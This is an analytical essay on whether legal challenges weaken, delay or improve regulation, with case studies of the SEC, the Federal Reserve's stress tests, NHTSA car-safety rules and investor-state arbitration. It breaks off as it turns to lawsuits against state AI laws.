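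The judges also found that the SEC had contradicted itself by assuming that shareholders would use the rule often when it described the benefits, and rarely when it described the costs. For example, if each nomination brought benefits of $1 million and costs of $2 million, an agency that assumed 100 nominations for the benefits and 20 for the costs would report a gain of $60 million, even though every nomination did more harm than good. The judges wrote that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits of the rule". *D.C. Circuit vacates SEC Proxy Access Rule* (2011), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, includes this quotation from the winning side.

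If we measure the public interest by the statute, as Carpenter suggests, this looks like a court holding an agency to its mandate. But Congress told the SEC to *consider* certain effects, and the judges arguably turned this into a duty to quantify them. Some benefits of the rule, such as directors paying more attention to shareholders, are hard to quantify, while the cost of an election campaign is easy to estimate. A court that insists on figures will therefore tend to favour the side that complains about costs.

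The court may also have misidentified what was wrong with the rule. *The Long Road Back* (2012) describes the rule as clearly flawed but inadequate cost-benefit analysis as an unlikely cause. If so, the plaintiffs defeated a bad rule for the wrong reason, and the SEC learned the wrong lesson about how to write a better one.

In September 2011 the SEC said it would not ask the full court or the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, said she was still committed to making it easier for shareholders to nominate directors. The ruling left the SEC free to readopt the rule with a better analysis, but it never did. It did let a related change take effect that allowed shareholders to propose proxy access at individual companies, and many large companies have since adopted proxy access.

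### What the SEC changed afterwards

On 16 March 2012 the SEC's lawyers and economists sent its rule-writing staff a memorandum on economic analysis. In every analysis, staff now had to explain why the SEC needed a rule, describe what would happen without it (the baseline), identify alternatives, and assess the costs and benefits of the proposal and the main alternatives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2013) links the baseline requirement to the annuities case that the SEC lost in 2010.

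The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Evolving Role of Economic Analysis in SEC Rulemaking* (2015) attributes the review behind the memorandum to both court defeats and criticism from members of the Senate Banking Committee. American Banker reported that the SEC's inspector general had also criticised the agency's analyses in January 2012. Schapiro told Congress that economists had to play a central role in rulemaking, from identifying the problem to comparing possible solutions.

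The SEC also became more careful in public. While it was deciding which companies would count as dealers in swaps, a type of derivative, it made a special effort to publish its economic data and ask for comments, according to a 2012 report in elEconomista. This precaution against lawsuits may well have improved the rule. The Chamber called the memorandum a good step and asked for more, including a requirement to revisit rules after two years.

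Two studies examined whether the SEC's analyses got better. Hester Peirce and Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, scored seven major SEC rules from before the memorandum and one from after it, using a system that researchers had already applied to executive agencies' rules. According to ThinkAdvisor (2014), they found that the SEC's earlier work was "significantly inferior" to that of executive agencies. In *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable*, Ellig (2016) treated the D.C. Circuit's decisions as a natural experiment and reported that the quality of the SEC's analyses had since improved.

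The improvement is plausible, but it is hard to credit to the court alone, because Congress and the inspector general were pressing for the same thing at the same time. A scoring system can also reward an agency for writing a longer analysis that has no effect on its decision. And neither study measured how fast the SEC wrote rules or how strict they were, so they can't show whether the SEC paid for better analysis with slower or weaker regulation. (Peirce later became an SEC commissioner, and in 2023 she voted against the rules in the next case.)

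### The private fund rules

Private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, invest money for institutions and wealthy people. In August 2023 the SEC adopted rules for the advisers who run them. The rules would have required advisers to report fees and performance every quarter and limited their freedom to give some investors better terms than others. The SEC estimated that the rules would cost the industry $5.4 billion and take millions of hours of employees' time, an estimate the court later cited, according to JD Supra.

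Within days of the rules' adoption, six trade associations asked a court to set them aside, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Vacates Private Fund Adviser Rules in Entirety* (2024). They filed in the Fifth Circuit rather than in Washington. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi and has a reputation as a favourable place to challenge federal regulation. A national industry can usually find or form an association with an office in the right state, so it has more choice of court than a single small firm does.

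On 5 June 2024 three judges unanimously struck down all the rules. The SEC had relied on two sections of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and the court held that neither gave it the power to write these rules. Costs and benefits played no part in the result. The court read section 211(h) as protecting ordinary retail customers, who mostly can't invest in private funds. Section 206(4) allows the SEC to act against fraud, but the court found no close connection between the rules and fraud. JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates the SEC's Private Fund Adviser Rules* explains that the judges considered the fund itself to be the adviser's client, so the adviser owes disclosure to the fund and not to its investors. Congress had also deliberately exempted private funds from the detailed rules that apply to mutual funds.

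The SEC could have fixed the proxy access rule with more economic analysis, but that would not have fixed these rules, because the SEC lacked the power to make them. The agency did not take the case to the full court or the Supreme Court, and the rules remain void.

It is unusually clear that the SEC retreated because it lost in court. The commissioners who had adopted the rules were still in office and had defended them there, so the SEC was not anticipating a loss or following new political leadership. It is less certain that the industry's money decided the case. Good lawyers and a choice of court probably helped, but the main argument was a reading of two short passages in a statute. The dissenting commissioners had already made much of that argument in public, so a challenger with little money could have copied their reasoning.

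### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

In July 2023, a month before it adopted the private fund rules, the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers who use predictive data analytics. The term covers AI as well as simpler software that predicts or influences what investors do. A trading app might, for example, learn which notifications make a customer trade more often, which earns the broker money but may cost the customer. The proposal required firms to find such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effect.

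The industry objected that the definition was far too broad. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, complained of broad and prescriptive burdens on firms' use of technology and data, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it said that it did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

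No court had ruled on the proposal, because a company must normally wait for a final rule before it sues. The SEC's lawyers had reason to expect trouble in court, since the proposal relied partly on section 211(h), which the Fifth Circuit had read narrowly the year before. But that does not show that the SEC withdrew the proposal to avoid a lawsuit, and the commissioners did not mention litigation when they withdrew it.

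A change of leadership is enough to explain the withdrawal. President Trump had replaced the SEC's chair with Paul Atkins, and the lawyers Mikkelson and Occhipinto (2025) told clients that the 14 withdrawals were a dramatic shift in priorities. Most observers had already doubted that the new commissioners would adopt the proposals, according to the law firm Proskauer. Atkins came closest to giving a reason nine days before the withdrawal, when he told Congress that the SEC was returning to "regular order". He promised longer comment periods and more attention to how rules overlap and burdens add up, according to Seward & Kissel, another law firm.

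Fear of the courts might still have slowed the previous commissioners, who left the proposal unfinished for about a year and a half, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Although the industry got what it wanted, present evidence doesn't justify counting this proposal as a victory for litigation.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the American central bank and also regulates large banks. Every year it runs a "stress test", which uses the Fed's own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Banks must hold capital to absorb such losses, and since 2020 the test has directly determined part of the amount each bank must hold, called the stress capital buffer.

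Until recently the Fed published the recession scenario each year but kept the details of its models secret. It said in 2019 that banks might otherwise change their businesses to get a better result without becoming safer. Banks complained that they could not check the models and that their requirements jumped unpredictably from year to year.

On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek comments on the models and on each year's scenarios before using them, and would average the results over two years. Reuters (2024) called this a major victory for Wall Street banks. The next day the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the Fed anyway, together with the American Bankers Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio associations.

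#### The banks' case

The Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024) mainly argues that the Fed's stress-test models and scenarios have the force of law because they decide how much capital a bank must hold, so the Administrative Procedure Act requires the Fed to publish them for comment first. It also argues that the Act and the constitutional right to due process forbid the government to judge companies by secret standards, and that the Fed failed to answer these objections properly when it adopted the system in 2019 and 2020. The plaintiffs did not object to stress tests or capital requirements themselves.

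They also responded to the Fed's worry about gaming, arguing that if a bank can improve its score without reducing its risk, the model has a weakness that outside experts could help to find. They said the Fed's supervisors could deal with any bank that abused the published models.

This is a serious legal argument, and it was strongest after 2020, when the Fed began to turn test results directly into binding requirements. The plaintiffs also had a legitimate reason to sue a day after the Fed's announcement. Their deadline to challenge some of the Fed's decisions was February 2025, six years after the first one. If they had waited and the Fed had changed its mind, they could have lost the right to challenge those decisions.

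#### Why the Fed gave way

The Fed attributed its announcement to an "evolving legal landscape" and to significant changes in administrative law. It did not name a case, but six months earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. (The banks' main claim, about notice and comment, relied on much older law.)

Michelle Bowman, who was already on the Fed's board in 2024, was more direct after becoming its vice chair for supervision. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025), she told her colleagues that the board had made its commitment "in the interest of avoiding litigation". She regretted that the board had known about the problems for years but acted only after a lawsuit became inevitable.

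Officials rarely admit this so plainly. Bowman had a motive to criticise the previous leadership, but she was in a position to know and her account fits the timing. Her account is good evidence that the board expected a lawsuit, but weaker evidence that it expected to lose. The regulator in the earlier worked example could back down for either reason.

New political leadership can't explain the original announcement. Trump had won the election but had not taken office, and Michael Barr, who has since become the main critic of the changes, was still in charge of supervision. The new leadership mattered more afterwards. In May 2025 the court paused the case at the request of both sides while the Fed worked on new rules. The Fed agreed to publish its models and propose the other changes by 30 September, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), and the parties later extended the pause to 15 October.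 The banks could therefore keep their lawsuit pending while the Fed wrote the rules they had asked for.

Bowman presented the proposals on 24 October. They would change the models as well as publish them. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test. That is around $115 billion of capital that would exist only in the projection, and the higher ratios would lower banks' capital requirements. The Fed had promised in December 2024 that its changes were not designed to materially alter overall requirements, and in the proposal it said a stricter model of banks' revenue would largely make up the difference. Barr doubted that this would last, because the revenue model would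 rely on the banks' own estimates.

The lawsuit did not require the Fed to make its models more lenient. The views of the people now in charge better explain that part of the change.

Barr also predicted that public comment would act as a "one-way ratchet" on capital requirements, because banks would object only where a model is too harsh. This is the same cherry-picking problem as in the Australian price controls, but at the consultation stage rather than on appeal. Other commenters might restore the balance, but the plaintiffs' examples offer little reassurance. The small businesses, civil rights advocates and academics they cited had criticised an earlier set of capital rules, which the Fed published for comment, as too strict or badly designed.

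The Fed could have answered the legal objection another way. Barr had suggested separating the test from the capital requirements and setting standard buffers by regulation, with extra capital for particular banks where necessary. The models would then no longer have determined what the law required of each bank, and the case for publishing them would have been much weaker. The threat of a lawsuit gave the Fed a reason to change the system, but the Fed did not have to choose the solution the banks preferred.

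In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. Barr dissented on the grounds that the Fed would ignore the latest information about banks' risks for a year (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules provide for annual comment on models and scenarios and for averaging over two years. On 3 December the banking groups told the court that they were dropping their case (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

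The banks thus got almost everything they had asked for without a judgment, so no court will decide in this case whether the old system was illegal. The banks may have only made the Fed obey the law, as any poor plaintiff with the same argument could have demanded, or they may have used a credible threat to win a change that the law did not require. The plaintiffs were well equipped to make such a threat. Their lawyers included Eugene Scalia, who had argued the 2011 proxy access case for the Business Roundtable and the Chamber, and the Chamber was again a plaintiff.

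### Why banks seldom sue their supervisors

Banks also deal with the Fed and other regulators through supervision. Examiners inspect a bank's loans and controls, give it a confidential rating and tell it privately what to fix. At the largest banks, these inspections continue all year. Supervisors' demands can cost a bank as much as a rule does, but banks challenge them in court far less often.

Part of the explanation is that courts normally review only an agency's final decisions, and an examiner's criticism is usually a step toward one. A bank can contest a formal enforcement order in court, but most disagreements end long before an agency issues one.

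Trade associations are also less useful here. The stress test plaintiffs could sue on their members' behalf because, as they told the court, the case raised a pure question of law and did not depend on any one bank's circumstances. But a dispute about whether a particular bank has underestimated its losses on office loans depends almost entirely on that bank's circumstances, so the bank would have to sue in its own name. It might also have to reveal a poor rating, which could alarm its investors and depositors.

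A bank that sued its regulator would also have to keep dealing with its examiners. Banks need regulators' approval for mergers and many other plans, and they may fear closer scrutiny if they antagonize them, whether or not that fear is justified. Galanter expected repeat players who depend on each other to settle their differences informally, and supervision gives banks and regulators constant opportunities to do so. Private requests sometimes work even in disputes over stress tests. In August 2024 the Fed reduced Goldman Sachs's capital buffer at the bank's request, the first time it had granted such a request, according to The Spokesman-Review.

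It is hard to tell how much each of these reasons matters, because confidential disputes leave few public traces. But the history of the stress test suggests that legal form matters. The test began as a tool for examining banks during the financial crisis, and the Fed could change its models freely. Once the results automatically set capital requirements, the models looked much more like rules, and the banks had something concrete to challenge. When the Fed gave way in 2024, it kept a separate "exploratory analysis" of other risks. The results of that analysis inform supervision but do not affect capital requirements, and the Fed publishes them only in aggregate.

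A regulator that relies on continuing supervision should therefore have less reason to soften its decisions for fear of a lawsuit. It can also respond to a new risk without waiting for public comments. But a bank has less protection against a mistaken or unfair judgement, which was one of Bowman's complaints about the stress tests. Confidentiality also makes other kinds of industry influence harder to detect. The Fed publishes each large bank's capital buffer, so anyone could see that Goldman's had fallen. If an examiner quietly drops a criticism of a bank's risk controls, neither a court nor the public is likely to find out.

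## Does fear of the courts weaken rules, delay them or improve them?

American legal scholars have debated "ossification", the claim that lawsuits and other checks have made federal rulemaking slow and rigid, since about 1990. Studies provide fairly good evidence that courts affect which tools agencies use, weaker evidence that they slow agencies down, and very little evidence about whether they make rules more lenient.

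### Why the effect is hard to measure

If officials drop an idea for fear of a lawsuit, it appears in neither counts of rules nor court records. Asking the agency doesn't solve this problem, because a regulator that has missed a deadline looks better if it can blame the courts, and one that wants fewer appeals has a reason to exaggerate the harm they do.

Growing totals can also hide a slowdown. The official code of federal rules grew about fivefold in the six decades after 1946, but as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in a 2008 overview, such totals don't show how fast agencies would have regulated without the extra procedures.

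Case studies reveal more about an agency's reasons, but most cases have more than one possible cause. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes this point about delays that critics blame on the White House budget office, which reviews major rules. Uncertainty about the policy or a disagreement inside the agency could have delayed the same rule just as long.

### From safety standards to recalls

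The best-known statement of the ossification claim is McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that notice-and-comment rulemaking had become so loaded with procedures, required analyses and outside review that it had lost much of its advantage over deciding cases one at a time. He also warned that agencies were starting to look for ways around it that gave the public less say. Part of his evidence came from legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's history of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator.

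Congress created NHTSA's forerunner in 1966 to make carmakers adopt safety technology they would not develop on their own. The agency's standards had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Almost as an afterthought, Congress also let the agency oversee recalls of defective cars.

The industry fought the standards in court. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) counts ten rulemaking cases between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six of them. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a technology was feasible. The agency often had none, because it was trying to force companies to develop equipment that hardly anyone used yet, and companies could sue before anyone had tried to comply.

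One of the defeats, in 1972, concerned a rule on "passive restraints", such as airbags, which protect people who don't fasten a seat belt. The court rejected most of Chrysler's objections but sent the rule back because the agency had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough.

NHTSA's recalls fared much better in court than its standards. Judges agreed that a safety-related part was defective if it failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if nobody had been hurt and the agency couldn't explain the failures. By the mid-1980s, according to Mashaw and Harfst, NHTSA had largely stopped issuing new standards and was concentrating on recalls.

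The change probably made the agency less effective, because recalls fix faulty parts such as brakes, while good standards can also protect drivers who make mistakes. A federal study in 2008 attributed only 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure and about 95% to drivers' mistakes or road conditions.

It is less clear that the carmakers captured the agency. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst blamed the legal environment and specifically rejected industry pressure as the explanation. Their 2017 article does include one sign of intent, though it is second-hand. A safety campaigner testified to the Senate that an industry executive had said carmakers opposed even minor proposals because a regulator tied up "in so many little things" would never reach the big ones.

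Elected politicians also pushed the agency away from standards. The 1972 ruling left carmakers free to use a device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Safety advocates thought it might save ten thousand lives a year, but drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned the device and strengthened the agency's power over recalls.

Mashaw and Harfst call the period from about 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of NHTSA's rulemaking, and they don't attribute it mainly to judges. Any one of three other causes might have been enough to produce it: White House reviewers delayed new rules, political appointees showed little enthusiasm for the agency's mission, and a powerful committee chairman in Congress blocked attempts to revive it.

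### Rules that nobody wants to challenge

NHTSA returned to rulemaking after 2000, mostly because Congress told it to. But its new standards usually either required equipment that carmakers already used or planned to use, or copied rules common abroad.

Power windows were the extreme case. Congress had asked the agency to consider windows that reverse when they hit something. NHTSA proposed to require this for windows that close fully at one touch, nearly all of which already did it, and estimated the costs and benefits of its proposal at zero. After protests from members of Congress, it withdrew the proposal in 2011. (The agency was not entirely to blame, because it had found almost no injuries left to prevent.)

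Lawsuits over NHTSA's rulemaking became rare. Courts decided 17 on the merits in the agency's first twenty years and only seven in the next thirty. Major carmakers and their trade associations brought none of the seven, and four came from public-interest groups or individuals who wanted the agency to do more.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that courts could hardly have held the agency back, because only about 2% of its rules faced such a challenge. Mashaw and Harfst reply that carmakers had no reason to sue over rules that required so little of them. As in the earlier worked example, a regulator that weakens its rules enough avoids being sued, so a low rate of litigation is consistent with either account.

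### Did the car safety agency really retreat?

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Coglianese (2013) also disputed Mashaw and Harfst's history of NHTSA. They had written that the agency produced 90% of its rules before 1974 and that none of the safety rules in force when they wrote dated from after 1976. Coglianese pointed out that the agency's safety rules filled 218 pages of the federal code in 1976 and 572 in 2002. Federal standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car between 1968 and 1978, and $760 between 1991 and 2001, both in 2002 dollars. One 1995 rule, on head protection in crashes, cost an estimated $641 million a year.

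He also thought the recall figures exaggerated the agency's activity, because they included recalls that manufacturers had started themselves. He offered other reasons for a slowdown. A new agency writes its basic rules first and then has fewer left to write, and NHTSA already had about 50 standards by 1976. Its budget had also changed, and public support for car safety rules had fallen.

These figures refute the claim that NHTSA gave up rulemaking for good. They are weaker evidence against a long pause, because pages of rules and costs per car are both running totals. A 1970 standard still adds to the price of a car built in 2001. Coglianese took his cost figures from a 2004 NHTSA report. Mashaw and Harfst cite the same report for the finding that costs changed little between 1974 and 1986, when no major new standard took effect. Both accounts can be true if the agency paused for a decade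 or more and then recovered.

Coglianese's other explanations could account for much of the pause, but they fit less well with the standards that the courts had rejected, because the agency had already decided it needed those. In 1978, for example, a court ruled against NHTSA's standard on antilock brakes, and the agency did not adopt its antilock rule for medium and heavy trucks until 1995. The dates alone don't show whether the defeat led to avoidable deaths in those 17 years or spared truckers an unreliable technology until manufacturers had improved it.

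### Has rulemaking slowed across the government?

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined whether courts slow rulemaking in general, though one agency's history can't settle that. The study covered every notice-and-comment rule proposed or adopted between 1950 and 1990 by the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. Supporters of the ossification thesis date the slowdown to the mid-1970s, so the study compared the years up to 1975 with 1976 to 1990.

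If the claim were right, the department should have issued fewer rules in the later period, abandoned more of its proposals, taken longer over the rest and relied more on informal documents. Yackee and Yackee found the evidence mixed and relatively weak. Even after 1975, the department issued historically large numbers of rules, and did so relatively quickly.

Other studies have similar findings. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Procedural constraints seemed, if anything, to speed rules up, although the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal got older. O'Connell (2007) analysed twenty years of agencies' semi-annual reports, and Coglianese quotes her conclusion that the administrative state "is not significantly ossified". Most recently, Yackee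 and Yackee surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders across all 50 states for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025). Their answers suggest that state agencies issue numerous rules too.

This is good evidence against the idea that lawsuits have paralysed American regulation, but it could easily miss delays confined to major rules. Suppose a department issues 95 minor rules a year, each taking six months, and five major ones, each taking two years. If fear of lawsuits doubles the time for the major rules to four years, the average rises only from 6.9 months to 8.1. Yet those five rules may matter more to the public than the other 95 combined, and they are the ones companies would pay lawyers to fight.

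Studies that measure the time from a proposal to a final rule also leave out everything before the proposal. An agency that spends an extra year preparing for a lawsuit before it publishes a proposal may even look quicker, because it has less to fix afterwards. That might help explain why agencies that face more litigation seem to finish somewhat faster. The 1970s brought many new environmental laws, which gave the Department of the Interior more rules to write regardless of what the courts were doing.

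Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that calling rulemaking quick or slow requires a standard for how long it should take. He suggested using either the deadlines Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet, or the opinions of people who know each agency's work, many of whom consider ossification a serious problem. He concluded that rulemaking is too slow by either measure. But an agency can miss a deadline because Congress gave it too little money or time, so these measures don't show whether courts caused the delay.

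In *Ossification Revisited* (2000), Jordan examined what agencies did after courts sent their rules back in 71 cases. He found that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals", as quoted in Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews. On this evidence, the SEC was unusual in never readopting its proxy access rule after losing in court in 2011.

Jordan accepted that courts might discourage agencies from attempting complex rules. His sample can't measure that, because it includes only rules that an agency was willing to adopt. His results do weaken one version of the ossification claim, that a single defeat in court usually ends a rule. To stop a rule for good, a company generally needs to win in court and have the agency give up on the rule.

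### Does a lawsuit damage the relationship?

*Litigating Within Relationships* (Coglianese, 1996) found that the outside groups with the most sustained relationships with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were also the most likely to sue it, and that they continued to work with it. This is evidence against the idea that the threat of a lawsuit might discourage an agency because suing would spoil its relations with the people it deals with every day.

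If lawsuits are routine at the EPA, its officials have less reason to fear the next one or to make concessions to prevent it. That counts against one way litigation could produce capture. But the finding also confirms that repeat players file many of the cases, as Galanter would have expected, and they are best placed to build a reputation for suing.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Banks rarely sue their supervisors, and carmakers rarely contest a recall. A retired NHTSA lawyer, quoted by Mashaw and Harfst, wrote in 2001 that when the agency and a manufacturer disagreed about a defect, the manufacturer almost always gave way before any formal decision. Case law favoured the agency, and the publicity could hurt sales. General Motors won a court case over the brakes on one range of cars but still lost customers. In a recall dispute, therefore, the company usually has more to fear from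 a public fight than the regulator does.

### When nobody is likely to sue

Raso (2015) provides the most direct evidence that the threat of a lawsuit changes agencies' behaviour. Federal agencies may skip public consultation under certain exemptions. The "good cause" exemption, for instance, applies when inviting comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Raso tested whether agencies use such exemptions more often when a lawsuit is unlikely.

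According to General Counsel News' *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, Raso found that agencies avoided rulemaking procedures for more than 90% of rules when the threat of a lawsuit was low. They avoided them less often as the threat increased, even though courts did not consistently enforce the procedures when somebody sued.

Most of this avoidance may be harmless. An agency is unlikely to be sued over a technical correction that everybody wants, and consulting on it would waste time. Using an exemption is also legal when its conditions are met. But the pattern suggests that agencies consult partly because they fear being sued if they don't, so that fear gives the public more chances to comment.

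The protection depends on someone being able and willing to sue. A large industry's lawyers will notice if an agency skips consultation on a rule that burdens the industry, but when a rule relaxes a duty and the people who lose from it are scattered or poor, the agency may run little risk by not consulting them. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) cites critics who accuse the administration of misusing the good cause exemption to speed up deregulation.

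Consultation is not always worth the time and expense, however. Worries about both have grown as the process has become more cumbersome and lawsuits more frequent, according to *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on agency procedure. An agency under pressure can respond by skipping consultation where it is willing to take the risk, or by avoiding binding rules altogether.

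NHTSA has turned increasingly to guidelines and voluntary agreements, which no court can enforce. It calls its policy statements on highly automated vehicles non-binding, though it might in practice enforce them through recalls. Mashaw and Harfst expect the agency's next legal battle to be over the boundary between guidance and rules.

The car safety history and Raso's data both support the conclusion that agencies tend to move towards regulatory methods that they can defend in court or that nobody will challenge. Whether the public gains depends on which method they abandon.

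### What investors' claims do to national laws

More than three thousand international investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims against governments before arbitration tribunals. Critics say these claims produce "regulatory chill", meaning that governments hold back good laws for fear of being sued.

A tribunal normally awards the investor money and cannot order a government to change its law, so a government that changes the law does so by choice. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, tracked disputed regulations after investors filed claims. An early version of the study, covering 1987 to 2018, found that governments undid about 24% of these regulations.

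That is a large share for a procedure that can't compel a repeal, but we can't count all of it as regulatory chill. Some governments may have decided the investor was right, and others may have changed course after an election. About three quarters of the regulations remained in place.

Tobacco companies brought some of the best-known claims. In 2010, subsidiaries of Philip Morris International challenged Uruguay over rules that required health warnings to cover 80% of a cigarette packet, up from 50%, and limited each brand to a single version. The tribunal eventually ruled for Uruguay. *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (2018) uses this dispute and others in Latin America and Australia to examine whether such claims hold back laws that would protect the public.

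A company can lose a case like this and still benefit if other governments wait to see who wins. Carolina Moehlecke's 2019 study of tobacco rules, which Poliscidata summarises, found such delays in both rich and developing countries. The delays affected the kinds of policy in dispute, not tobacco regulation as a whole, so she concluded that companies' power over governments is real but limited. The finding matters because it distinguishes delaying a law from abandoning it. A government that postpones a law until a legal question is settled may simply be careful, though the wait harms smokers.

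In *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation*, Berge and Berger (2021) used two datasets to test whether claims against a country's environmental measures influence its environmental regulation, and how the competence of its civil service alters the result. Other scholars of investment treaties cite this study, together with Moehlecke's, as evidence that claims often chill regulation.

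Greater government capacity could make a retreat from regulation either less or more likely. A ministry with good lawyers can recognise a weak claim and carry on, while a ministry without them may give in to a bluff. But a well-organised government is also more likely to pass a warning from its trade lawyers to its environmental officials. In a disorganised one, the officials may keep regulating because nobody has told them about the case. The evidence would suggest that governments retreat because they can't defend themselves only if those with less capacity retreated more often.

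These studies provide better evidence about strictness than anything in the American debate, because they follow particular policies through a dispute. But they apply imperfectly to domestic regulators, since a single award can cost a government a very large sum, while an American agency that loses in court usually only has to rewrite its rule.

### The case for judicial review

Scholars can criticize slow rulemaking without believing that agencies are always right. McGarity, one of these critics, praised the basic model of public comment followed by court review in Senate testimony. The model lets people affected by a rule take part directly in making it and requires the agency to explain what the rule is for.

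Officials who expect to defend their reasoning before a judge have a motive to check it first. Robert Kagan, a political scientist who has long studied American litigation, told The Regulatory Review in *Regulation in a Litigious State* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits makes officials keep more closely to their statutes. He said this tends to make them "more legalistic and unbending" but can also make them fully attentive to the law's purpose. Australia's energy regulator and the SEC after 2011 both showed some of each tendency.

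Courts also protect companies from arbitrary treatment. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit ruled against NHTSA because it had told Chrysler to recall cars for failing a seat belt test that the standard did not describe clearly enough for the company to know what it had to do. In the earlier case over General Motors' brakes, the agency's only evidence of a defect was complaints from drivers, which its own publicity may have encouraged, and the cars performed no worse than comparable models. If a regulator could win cases like these, it could punish almost any company it disliked.

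A wealthy company's argument can be right, and ordinary firms need the same right to sue when an official makes a mistake. If wealthy companies couldn't sue, courts would also be unable to correct errors in the rules with the largest economic effects.

Public-interest groups can use the courts to make a passive agency act. In 2007, advocates petitioned the EPA to end food uses of chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that damages the nervous system. The agency denied the petition. In *Lulac v. Michael S. Regan* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the EPA could not keep allowing residues of the chemical on food because it had not found them safe. The agency then banned the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops. Without the right to sue, the advocates would have had little means of ending the 14-year delay.

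Two years later a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, set the ban aside as arbitrary. Chervenak argues in *Incorrect & Pernicious* that this second ruling was mistaken. Whichever court was correct, the right to challenge the agency's decision helped each side in turn, and neither could rely on that decision being final.

Courts can also stop an agency from abandoning its own rules. Insurers challenged NHTSA's attempt to drop its requirement for passive restraints, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. More recently, industry groups and several states challenged a stricter EPA limit on fine particles in the air. The EPA first defended the limit but later asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down. The court refused, according to the ruling published by FindLaw, because it found no merit in the challengers' arguments or the agency's new ones.

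A captured agency that has come to share the industry's view might use a lawsuit to get rid of a lawful rule. A court makes that harder by insisting on hearing the merits, but it can't protect a rule that the agency never proposed.

### Telling healthy caution from capture

Both caution and capture can make a rule later and weaker, so researchers need evidence on which the two explanations disagree.

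| Evidence to examine | If the agency is being careful | If litigation is capturing it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rules with rich and poor opponents | It makes similar changes for both | It concedes more to the rich opponent |
| Its lawyers' private advice | It cuts the provisions they think unlawful | It also cuts provisions they expect to win on |
| What it does after a defeat | It repairs the fault and tries again | It drops the subject |
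| Lawsuits from the people a rule protects | It worries about these as much as industry's | It worries mainly about industry's |

Nobody seems to have collected all of this for any one agency. The private legal advice would be the most revealing but is the hardest to get, because agencies normally keep it confidential. Without it, a researcher could check whether the cuts between draft and final rules correlate with the strength of the legal objections or with the objectors' resources.

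Most of the agencies in Jordan's 71 cases managed to pursue their goals after losing, which favours the benign explanation on the third point. The history of car safety is more troubling. NHTSA spent years requiring little that carmakers were not already doing, and Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may well have led to deaths.

But the same history also counts against money as the main cause. The carmakers had as many lawyers when they fought recalls as when they fought standards, yet they won most of the early cases over standards and lost most of those over recalls. They then largely stopped contesting recalls. The difference was the law that the judges applied. A large legal budget let the companies test every weakness in NHTSA's powers, but it gained them much less where the courts had made those powers strong.

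## What have legal challenges done to AI rules so far?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, sued three American states over AI laws. By late November 2026 it had not won a contested ruling in any of the cases. It had, however, obtained an order that stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing an AI law, because the attorney general agreed to it.

Court defeats alone are therefore a poor measure of what lawsuits do. An episode is a *court loss* if a judge blocked the rule or struck it down over the government's objection. Other episodes are anticipatory effects, and some are neither. (A federal judge did strike down two Californian laws on election deepfakes in 2025, but those laws restricted what people and platforms could publish, not how companies build or use AI.)

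### What a company can argue

Most American AI rules are state laws, so most of the arguments against them come from the US Constitution.

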